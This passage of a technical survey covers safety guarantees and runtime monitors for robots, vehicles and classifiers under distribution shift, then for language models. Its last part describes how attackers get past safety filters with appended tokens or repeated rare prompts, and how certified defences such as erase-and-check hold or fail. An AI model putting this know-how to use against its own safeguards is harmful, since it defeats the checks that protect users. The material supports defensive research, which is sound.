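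If the gap τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the detector accepts a new input when it lies within a distance τ of some recorded input. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because those are all more than τ from every recorded input. At first it rejects many familiar inputs, but it rejects fewer as the recorded data fill in the familiar region.

Suppose the robot could measure friction. Its dry floors have a friction coefficient of at least 0.6 and the mopped floor has 0.3, so the developers might choose τ = 0.25, and the detector would reject the mopped floor. But a damp floor with friction 0.4 lies within 0.25 of a recorded floor at 0.6, so the detector would accept it, and at 2 m/s the robot would need 0.51 m to stop. To choose τ correctly, the developers would have to know how close an unsafe floor's friction can be to a dry floor's, which they can't learn from logs of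 dry floors.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties.

### Three types of monitor on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three types of monitor for the runway-finding network described earlier. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The network's output was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by their strict criterion.

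The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation, which other sensors would measure, with the limits in the operational design domain. The image monitor checks whether brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges are within their usual ranges in the training images. The box monitor resembles the one for the Audi network, but its boxes contain only last-layer values from correct detections. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

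| Monitor | Network wrong, image accepted | Network right, image rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the images the network got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. The network was therefore only slightly more likely to be right on an image that passed all three than on any other. The ODD and image monitors did hardly better than rejecting images at random. The box monitor was more selective, since 38% of the images it rejected were ones the network got wrong.

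The monitors ranked differently when the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught about one in 17 of the wrong outputs. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together caught fewer than a third of those errors.

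The best monitor therefore depended on what was unusual about the images, and developers cannot know that in advance for a novel state. Combining monitors helps but causes more false alarms. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors still reject too many usable images to be suitable for safety-critical systems.

### Testing whether a performance bound still holds

A monitor can also track how well the system performs rather than whether its inputs look familiar. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built such a test on the PAC-Bayes bounds described earlier. They used a version of the bound that applies to one fixed controller, so a single robot's performance record is enough to test the bound.

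Let C̄ be the upper limit on the controller's average cost under P, and let C_new be its average cost in n new runs. The test concludes that performance has become worse if

**C_new − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > C̄.**

The square root allows for chance variation in the new runs. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, where δ is the chance that the limit C̄ was wrong. A second test uses a lower limit on the cost to establish that performance has not become worse. If neither test is conclusive, the answer is "unknown".

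In one experiment, Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, three failures in four attempts are enough to raise an alarm. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the alarm came after four attempts in simulation and after three with a real arm. The 5% limit holds only if the number of attempts is fixed beforehand. A monitor that repeats the test after every attempt has more chances to raise a false alarm, and they leave such continuous use to future work.

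They also tested a small drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. Its penalty score rose as it came within 30 cm of an obstacle, so near misses counted as well as collisions. When a fan blew at its highest setting, about 5 m/s, the test detected the change within ten flights, even though a depth image contains no information about wind. When the researchers instead narrowed the gaps between obstacles, ten flights gave only 81% confidence that performance had become worse, short of the required 95%.

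The performance test also rarely raised an alarm when a change was harmless. In simulation, the researchers placed four obstacles at random, which left the drone's average cost almost the same as in training. The performance test raised an alarm on 0.1% of the test sets, while two standard OOD detectors did so on 100% and 98.6%.

### What the braking robot could learn from its own runs

The braking robot cannot observe friction, just as the drone cannot observe wind, so a performance test could in principle detect the mopped floor. Suppose the guaranteed collision rate is 0.3%, and 5% of runs now end in a collision on wet floor. With δ′ = 0.05, detecting this with the inequality above would typically take about 680 runs, including 34 collisions. An exact binomial calculation needs far fewer runs. Two collisions in the first 40 would be sufficient evidence, since at a rate of 0.3%, two or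 more would occur about 0.7% of the time.

Recording the stopping distance could avoid collisions altogether. At 1.5 m/s on the mopped floor, the robot stops safely after 0.38 m, which is further than in any logged run. If nothing had changed, the probability of a new record would be at most 1 in 1,001. The method needs only a measurement of the outcome, not a model of friction. But if the robot's first wet run is at 2 m/s, the monitor raises the alarm only when the robot collides.

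### Predicting a collision before it happens

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that raises its alarm earlier. A network takes a vehicle's last five recorded states and predicts the next five. The monitor uses these predictions to calculate how much room the vehicle will have beyond a required minimum distance from every obstacle, and it raises an alarm if that room is smaller than a safety margin.

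Adaptive conformal inference, described earlier, sets the margin. The target is for the error to stay within the margin 90% of the time. With the settings in the experiments, the guaranteed average over T steps is

*0.9 − 21/T.*

This holds under any distribution shift, but it is weak over short periods. For a run of 200 steps, the longest in one of the experiments, it guarantees an average of 79.5%, and for 23 steps or fewer it guarantees nothing.

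Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor. The monitor saves cases where the prediction was badly wrong, groups similar ones, and trains an additional predictor for each group. During operation, it chooses the predictor that best fits the current situation.

The monitor was tested on two simulated vehicles. In each cell below, the first number is the share of safety violations that were preceded by an alarm, and the second is the share of alarms that were correct.

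| Unfamiliar condition | Prediction alone | With adaptive margin | With margin and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 laser distance readings missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Small car, strong noise in the distance readings | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles instead of one | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

After retraining, the monitor raised the alarm nearly five steps before the violation on average, close to the maximum possible. But the retraining used runs recorded under the unfamiliar condition, so when the car first loses five readings, it has to rely on the monitor without retraining, which detects 56% of violations.

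The monitor also needs the actual outcome, five steps after each prediction, to adjust its margin. Lin and colleagues assume it has exact values for the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle's position. In the small-car tests, the missing readings affected only the car's controller, while the monitor received exact positions. A monitor that relied on the damaged sensor might perform much worse.

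### Verifying a certificate while the system runs

A proof can also be carried out while the system runs. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) consider controllers that come with a barrier function B, a neural network that assigns a number to each state. B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system's motion must never take B from zero or above to below zero. If these conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

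Verifying these conditions for all states takes a lot of computing time. In an example where one satellite approaches another, the state has three position and three velocity coordinates. An existing verifier needed 50 seconds for the smallest barrier network and had no result after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

Any single flight passes through only a tiny part of the state space. A grid with 10 points in each of six dimensions has a million points, while a path through the same space may need only about 10. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the barrier function only where the satellite could go next:

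1. The monitor observes the current state.
2. From the equations of motion and the limits on thrust, it calculates a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time.
3. If this region contains no unsafe state, there is nothing more to check.
4. Otherwise, the monitor finds where B equals zero inside the region. It checks the conditions there using linear inequalities, one pattern of active neurons at a time.
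5. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fallback.

The monitor has to look far enough ahead to allow for its own computing time. Suppose it observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check takes less than ε and covers the next 2ε + h seconds, an all-clear is always valid for at least the next h seconds.

The monitor ran on 323 simulated flights. For the barrier network that the existing verifier could not settle in two hours, it found violations on 5 flights with a 4-second lookahead and on 164 with a 20-second lookahead. A violation means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could reach, but the satellite may still be safe. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between observations. But the theorem requires every check to finish before the next observation,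 which an average cannot establish.

The method finds faults in the certificate, but it relies on correct equations of motion. If the braking robot's equations assume a friction coefficient of at least 0.6, the calculated region at 2 m/s ends 0.34 m ahead. The obstacle at 0.5 m appears out of reach, so the monitor raises no alarm on the mopped floor. If the equations allowed a coefficient as low as 0.3, the monitor would raise the alarm there, but also on every dry floor at that speed.

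### What has to happen after an alarm

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an established design called the Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally runs the system. When the monitor detects that the conditions for relying on the learned controller no longer hold, control passes to a simpler one that has been verified as safe. The simpler controller might brake, hover or continue at low speed. In a variant called shielding, the learned controller stays in charge, and the system blocks or changes only its unsafe actions.

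Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check every property a proof relies on, because some depend on hidden physical states or on the future. They also say that the simpler fallback controller is verified to be safe only within a defined range of conditions. A novel state may lie outside that range too, and then neither controller is guaranteed to be safe.

For the braking robot, the fallback is to brake fully. If t is the time between the alarm condition arising and the brakes acting, the distance to the obstacle must be at least

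**v·t + v²/(2μg),**

where μ is the friction of the floor the robot is actually on. With t = 0.1 s and a speed of 2 m/s, that is 0.54 m on the smoothest dry floor and 0.88 m on the mopped one. Developers who verified the fallback with dry-floor friction would expect an alarm at 0.6 m to be early enough, but on the mopped floor the robot would still hit the obstacle. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for satellites: close to the limit of the certified region, a fallback may act too late.

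An earlier, milder response, such as slowing to the 0.99 m/s that is safe even at a friction coefficient of 0.1, leaves more room for error. Slowing from 2 m/s to that speed takes about half a metre on the mopped floor, so the alarm has to come while the path ahead is still clear.

Some systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft on final approach must keep flying, so if its monitors reject the camera image because of fog, another instrument or the crew must be able to take over in the same fog.

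## What can be guaranteed after an arbitrary change if the system may stop?

If a system can safely stop or decline to answer, its developers can guarantee few errors under any deployment distribution Q, even one that shares no inputs with the training distribution P. The guarantee limits errors when the system answers, but sets no fixed limit on how often it declines in deployment. It also depends on conditions that can fail after a change as ordinary as mopping the floor.

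### Why the system must be able to abstain

Suppose the braking robot gets a sensor that measures the friction of the floor ahead. A classifier uses this reading to predict whether the robot, travelling at 2 m/s, would hit an obstacle. The developers do not know the formula for stopping distance and have only logs from dry floors, where the robot never collided.

These logs fit at least two rules. One is that the robot never collides, and the other, which is true, is that it collides whenever friction is below 0.41. The two rules predict opposite outcomes on the mopped floor, where friction is 0.3. If every floor in deployment is wet, the classifier's error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, however many dry runs the logs contain.

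In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note that learning under arbitrary shift is known to be impossible, so recent work lets the classifier abstain. A classifier that abstains on the mopped floor makes no errors there under either rule. Abstaining everywhere would also prevent errors, so a useful guarantee must limit how often the classifier abstains.

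### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed such a guarantee and called it PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h may answer. If f is the true rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

**P(x outside S) + Q(x in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.**

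This must hold for every P, every Q and every f in a chosen class of rules C. The first term is the share of training-like inputs that the classifier rejects. The second is the share of deployment inputs that it accepts and gets wrong.

The second term measures errors on accepted inputs as a fraction of all deployment inputs, including rejected ones. With ε = 5%, a classifier that accepts only a tenth of deployment inputs could be wrong on half of those it accepts.

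No learner can guarantee a fixed limit on rejections under Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that nobody could predict from the training data. But the rejection rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. In a building where a fifth of the floors are wet and the rest resemble the logs, the classifier rejects at most 20% + ε of the floors.

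### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h so that it makes no errors on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training example, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most accepted deployment inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
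4. Otherwise stop, and let h answer on everything that remains.

For the robot, let C contain every rule of the form "the robot collides exactly when friction lies in a certain interval", including the empty interval. The ten training floors have friction 0.60, 0.63, 0.66 and so on up to 0.87, and the robot collided on none of them. The developers measure friction on ten floors in a new building and find 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.61, 0.65, 0.68, 0.71, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.85. They set ε to 10%.

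The classifier h predicts that the robot never collides. The interval where an alternative classifier predicts a collision cannot contain any training value, so it must lie between two neighbouring training values or outside their range.

| Round | Best rival: collision if friction is | Disagrees with h on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.59 | 3 of 10 floors | reject friction from 0 to 0.59 |
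| 2 | 0.605 to 0.625 | 1 of 10 floors | stop |

The classifier now abstains on the three wet floors and predicts "no collision" on the other seven.

The true rule is in C and agrees with h on the training examples, so it was a possible rival in every round. If h accepted and misclassified more than 10% of the deployment floors, Rejectron would have found a rival that disagreed with h at least as often, and it would not have stopped. Rejections under P stay rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example and the rejected region cannot become complicated enough to fit the training sample by chance. Its complexity is limited because each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

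A simpler method, rejecting every input whose answer the training data don't determine, would reject all ten floors, because a tiny collision interval around 0.61 is also consistent with the logs. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that this method can reject everything even when P and Q are the same.

Rejectron avoids this by tolerating some errors. If only one of the ten floors were wet, no rival would disagree with h on more than 10% of the floors. Rejectron would accept the wet floor, and its guarantee would still hold even if a robot relied on the prediction there and crashed.

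### How much data the guarantee needs

For future inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* under P and makes errors on at most 2ε* under Q, where

*ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.*

Here n is both the number of labelled examples and the number of unlabelled inputs, and d is the VC dimension of C, which is 2 for intervals. At 95% confidence, 1,000 of each give an error limit of 79%, which is almost useless, and a million of each give 3.1%. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whereas in ordinary learning from noiseless examples with P = Q it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes no learner can improve on the 1/√n limit by more than logarithmic factors.

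Kalai and Kanade obtain the faster rate by giving each abstention a fixed cost a, with an error costing 1. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so that the total cost is as low as possible under the worst rule consistent with the training data. The expected cost per deployment input is then at most

**a · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.**

If an abstention is weighted a tenth as heavily as an error and a fifth of the floors are wet, 1,000 examples give a limit of about 0.07. The algorithm does not need P or Q as input.

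### Three conditions behind the guarantee

The guarantee allows any Q, but it requires three conditions. One is that the true rule belongs to the limited class C. If the best rule in C is wrong on a fraction η of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

The true rule must also be the same in training and deployment, which is the covariate shift assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a detector for illegal images, which violates this assumption if the law changes.

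Finally, the learner needs unlabelled deployment inputs before it decides where to abstain. Any classifier that is sometimes wrong misclassifies some input that looks ordinary, and an attacker can submit that input thousands of times. The learner can detect that something is unusual only by examining the inputs together. Developers can meet this condition if they classify inputs in batches or can measure the floors before the robot drives on them.

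Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half the images in one test set were capitals, and half in the other were barely altered copies of letters that the classifier had misclassified. They used a simplified, single-round method that trains a second classifier to tell training images from deployment images, then rejects those that look like deployment images. With a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both test sets and rejected few images that resembled the training data. SelectiveNet, an existing method that judges each image separately, handled the capitals well but failed on the altered copies.

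### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment set

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner makes a single decision about the whole deployment set. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it by two requirements, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε under Q.
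- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the learner accepts.

One of their algorithms compares the moments of the deployment inputs with those of the training distribution. Moments are averages of products of the input variables, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. If the moments nearly match up to a chosen degree, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and answers with its sign. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small in training, because matching moments keep that gap small in deployment too.

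The completeness requirement does not cover small shifts, and Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out that earlier TDS algorithms could reject a whole test set after a tiny shift. Their "tolerant" version accepts shifts of up to roughly ε in total variation distance. In the building where a fifth of the floors are wet, a TDS learner may still reject the whole building, while a PQ learner can reject only the wet floors.

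### The two kinds of learning are equally hard

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that judging a whole set of inputs is computationally equivalent to judging each input individually if the learner has to work for every training distribution.

Turning a PQ learner into a TDS learner is straightforward: accept the deployment set if the PQ learner rejects only a few of its inputs. The new result goes in the other direction:

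1. Run the TDS learner. If it accepts, use its classifier on every input.
2. If it rejects, it has told deployment inputs apart from training inputs, using m deployment inputs. Start with a set of m training inputs, on which it would usually accept, and replace them one at a time with deployment inputs.
3. At some replacement, the probability of acceptance must fall by at least 1/m of the total drop. This gives a weak test that can be applied to a single input.
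4. Use the weak test to divide the inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again within each region.
5. Repeat until the TDS learner accepts in a region or almost all the inputs that reach it come from only one of the two distributions.

The system abstains in regions that contain almost only deployment inputs, so it rejects few inputs from the training distribution P. It can give any answer in regions that contain almost only training inputs, because few deployment inputs fall there. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner has supplied an accurate classifier.

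The proof also transfers hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning. These results concern computing time, since a learner with enough data may still take too long to find a good rule. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that, given any labelled dataset, finds the rule in C with the fewest errors. This problem is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

A halfspace is a linear classifier that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Klivans and colleagues combine their proof with a result from *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) to show that TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of rules that require on the order of 1/ε halfspaces to agree. They describe learning such rules with even two halfspaces as a long-standing open problem. TDS learning of halfspaces remains hard even if every input lies at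 some distance from the boundary.

Developers can avoid these results if the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. The assumption concerns P, which they can compare with their data, and leaves Q arbitrary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time PQ algorithm for rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, under a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to regression with neural networks. These are mathematical results about idealised distributions, not tests of deployed systems.

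### Asking for labels

Klivans and colleagues also show that halfspaces become easy to learn if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the deployment set. Their algorithm requests labels for many random points, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. This average estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The classifier then answers only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that a small error in direction would not change the answer. A mathematical transformation ensures that enough training inputs are that far away, and the algorithm repeats the procedure for the rest. With high probability, every answer the classifier gives is correct, wherever the input comes from.

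The robot's collision rule is a halfspace if the inputs are v² and μ, because the robot collides exactly when v² > 9.81μ. This rule is easy to learn because it has only two inputs, and learning becomes hard as the number of inputs grows. But to answer a query about 2 m/s and friction 0.3, somebody has to wet a floor in a test hall and run the robot there. The published algorithm also queries random points in every direction, and some of these would have negative friction, so they could not be tested.

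### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot's actions affect which states it reaches next, so one mistake can lead to many more. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions. The learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the same expert's states in the new environment, like dashcam videos without the driver's steering commands.

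Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, is easiest to explain for policies that always choose the same action in the same state:

1. From a finite class of policies, keep those that reproduce every recorded expert action, and choose one of them to control the system.
2. Use the state recordings from the new environment to select a small set of rivals from the remaining policies. For any policy consistent with the training data, the rivals should rarely raise their first disagreement later than that policy would.
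3. Run the chosen policy and compare its action with the rivals' actions at every step. Stop as soon as any rival disagrees.

If the expert's own policy is in the class, it is consistent with the training data, so the system usually acts exactly as the expert would until the rivals cause it to stop.

The guarantee limits the chance that the system stops during a run in the training environment. It also limits the regret in the new environment, which is how much the system's expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's over the same period. With 1,000 candidate policies, 100,000 recordings from each environment and up to 140 rivals, the theorem gives a stopping rate of at most 1% and a regret of at most about 17% of the largest possible cost of a run, at 95% confidence. If a collision costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the system's chance of colliding before it stops is at most about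 17 percentage points above the expert's. These figures don't depend on the number of steps in a run, provided that neither the number of candidate policies nor the largest possible cost grows with it.

Goel and colleagues tested a practical version in five simulated environments, with 30 expert recordings from each training environment. When the rival policies disagreed, the expert took over. For policies that choose actions partly at random, the system added up small disagreements and gave the expert control when the total exceeded a limit. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the learned policy and the expert this closed.

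| Environment | Change | Gap closed | Training runs handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (video game) | harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (video game) | harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (video game) | harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walking robot | motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The theorem's guarantee does not cover these runs, because the researchers replaced the full set of consistent policies with a few separately trained ones. Except in the pendulum test, randomly chosen rivals did about as well as the selected ones. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

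Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has practical limits. Recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment. After a large change, the system may stop in nearly every run. The method also assumes that an expert can take over at any moment at no cost.

### The braking robot without a friction sensor

If the robot has no friction sensor and always drives at 2 m/s, its readings at 0.5 m from the obstacle are the same on every floor. But the correct prediction is "no collision" on dry floors and "collision" on the mopped floor, which breaks the condition that the true rule stays the same.

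Rejectron finds no rival to h, because any rule that agrees with h on the dry runs also agrees with it on the wet ones. It therefore accepts every input, and in the building where a fifth of the runs cross wet floor, it is wrong on 20% of all runs there, whatever ε the developers chose. A TDS learner must also accept under the completeness requirement, because the readings have the same distribution as in training.

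Some guarantees allow the rule to change by adding a term λ, the smallest total of training error and deployment error that any single rule in C can achieve. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) proves that deployment error can be limited to the sum of λ, a measure of how far the input distributions differ, and a small ε. For the robot, λ is 20%, because the rule "no collision" is always right in training and wrong on a fifth of the deployment runs. The input distributions are identical, so the bound is just above 20%, close to the true rate. But Stavropoulos notes that λ cannot generally be estimated without deployment labels, which for the robot requires finding out which runs would end in a collision.

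SeqRejectron has the same problem. An expert who sees the water would brake earlier, but the recorded states contain only speed and distance. Every policy consistent with the dry-floor recordings keeps driving until the robot is 0.5 m from the obstacle, so no rival disagrees before then. At 0.3 m, the robot is still moving at 1.68 m/s on the wet floor, compared with at most 1.28 m/s on dry floors. The rivals may disagree in this unfamiliar state, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

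Goel and colleagues found similar failures. When they shoved the walking robot once at the start of a run, their method closed none of the gap, because the later states resembled those from training. Under wind or a milder loss of motor torque, it closed only 11% to 14%. They report that the method helps less when a change does not lead to unfamiliar states, or leads to them too late for the expert to recover.

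## How far do these guarantees reach for language models and agents?

A language model accepts any text as a prompt, so nobody can write down the range of its inputs as the robot's developers did with speed and friction. The verifiers described earlier also cannot handle networks this large. Published guarantees therefore treat the model as a black box or apply to a filter around it. Their domain is usually a set of calibration prompts, a test suite or a list of allowed changes to a prompt. In deployment, users and attackers choose the prompts, which may fall outside that domain.

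### Removing false statements from an answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply conformal prediction to generated text. Their method deletes the least certain statements until everything that remains is probably true:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and a scoring method rates the confidence in each claim. One such method generates five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
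2. People check the claims in the answers to n calibration prompts. For each prompt, r is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
3. From the n values of r and the allowed error rate α, the developers calculate the threshold q as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
4. For a new prompt, the system deletes all claims that score below q and merges the rest into an answer.

If the new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts and no two values of r are equal, then

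**1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).**

With 50 prompts and α = 0.2, q is the 41st smallest r, and the probability is 41/51, or about 80%.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections.

| Prompts | Fully correct answers before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30% | 80% |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 78% | 93% |
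| Mathematics problems | 75% | 95% |

For the biographies, this meant deleting about half the claims. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the method can meet a strict target by returning nothing. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning and also requires the remaining steps to be coherent.

### When answers differ from the calibration data

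In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on non-exchangeable data. They calibrated it for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, once with that model's own answers and once with the GPT-4 data from Mohri and Hashimoto. With the GPT-4 data, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and did not consistently meet it with other models.

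In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of correct answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose. When the calibration data contained the same proportion of false claims as the test data, the filter came close to its target, but many more answers were empty. With 10% in calibration and 25% in the test, it still fell far short.

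New topics can have the same effect. If a tenth of users ask about a subject missing from the calibration prompts, and a false claim survives in every answer they receive, the overall share of answers without false claims drops from the guaranteed 80% to 72%.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Deployed language models process billions of prompts a day, but a test suite typically has hundreds or thousands. If 1,000 independent test prompts produce no harmful output, the zero-failure bound limits the rate to 0.3%, which still allows three million harmful outputs per billion prompts.

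Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test prompt. A model's output is partly random, so they estimate a prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an output shows the behaviour in question. For n prompts, the chance of at least one such output is

*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).*

If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 63%, although no single prompt is likely to work.

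Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, which a small test suite may not contain. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Using extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

**−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k).**

They fit the constants C and k to the ten highest values in the test suite and extrapolate. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

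The researchers tested this on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, including test suites of only 100 prompts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

These figures describe past accuracy. Unlike a PAC bound, they don't give a limit that holds with a stated confidence, and the test suite cannot show that the fitted curve continues beyond it. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may start using it in new settings.

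### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including any of the prompts that make up one in 100,000. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can submit it 200 times. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. The attacker can also share the prompt with others. A limit on the average failure rate over independent draws does not apply to prompts chosen this way.

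Attackers also respond to defences. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes how early automated attacks added meaningless strings of text to a harmful request. Filters could detect this gibberish, but newer attacks produce natural-looking text that gets past them. A defence that works can therefore make a test suite of known attacks outdated. In the car simulation described earlier, researchers could allow for the pedestrian's reaction by assuming a limit on its size, but it is hard to see what would justify such a limit on how attackers respond.

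### A certificate against added text

Kumar and colleagues propose a guarantee that makes no assumption about how an attacker chooses the added text. Its domain contains every prompt made by adding at most d tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request P. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 20, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions. Their procedure, called erase-and-check, covers them all with 21 checks:

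1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, continuing until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter judges any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the versions is P itself. The procedure therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would have recognised P. Averaged over any collection of harmful requests, this gives

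**detection rate after the attack ≥ the filter's detection rate on the original requests.**

A filter based on the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a smaller, specially trained filter detected all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified rates, so the researchers did not have to run attacks to obtain them. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two filters accepted 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

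The procedure can also handle tokens scattered throughout a prompt, but the number of versions grows quickly as more tokens are erased. A 30-token prompt has 768,212 versions with up to six tokens erased. The smaller filter took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

Like a proof over a ball around an image, the certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the allowed changes. Rewording the request is not an allowed change, so a paraphrase is covered only if the filter recognises the paraphrase itself. The certified rate comes from one collection of requests, and the smaller filter was trained on others from the same collection. If the 120 requests were independent draws, the zero-failure bound would limit that filter's miss rate for such requests to 2.5%, at 95% confidence. But an attacker can search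 for a request that the filter misses, and that request would get through without any added text.

SmoothLLM, another defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after at least k changes, and uses observed attacks to inform the bounds.

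The certificate then depends on future attacks being no more robust than the observed ones. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over 11 independently altered copies. An attack that survives 20% of alterations succeeds about 1% of the time, but one that survives half of them succeeds half the time.

### From single answers to long tasks

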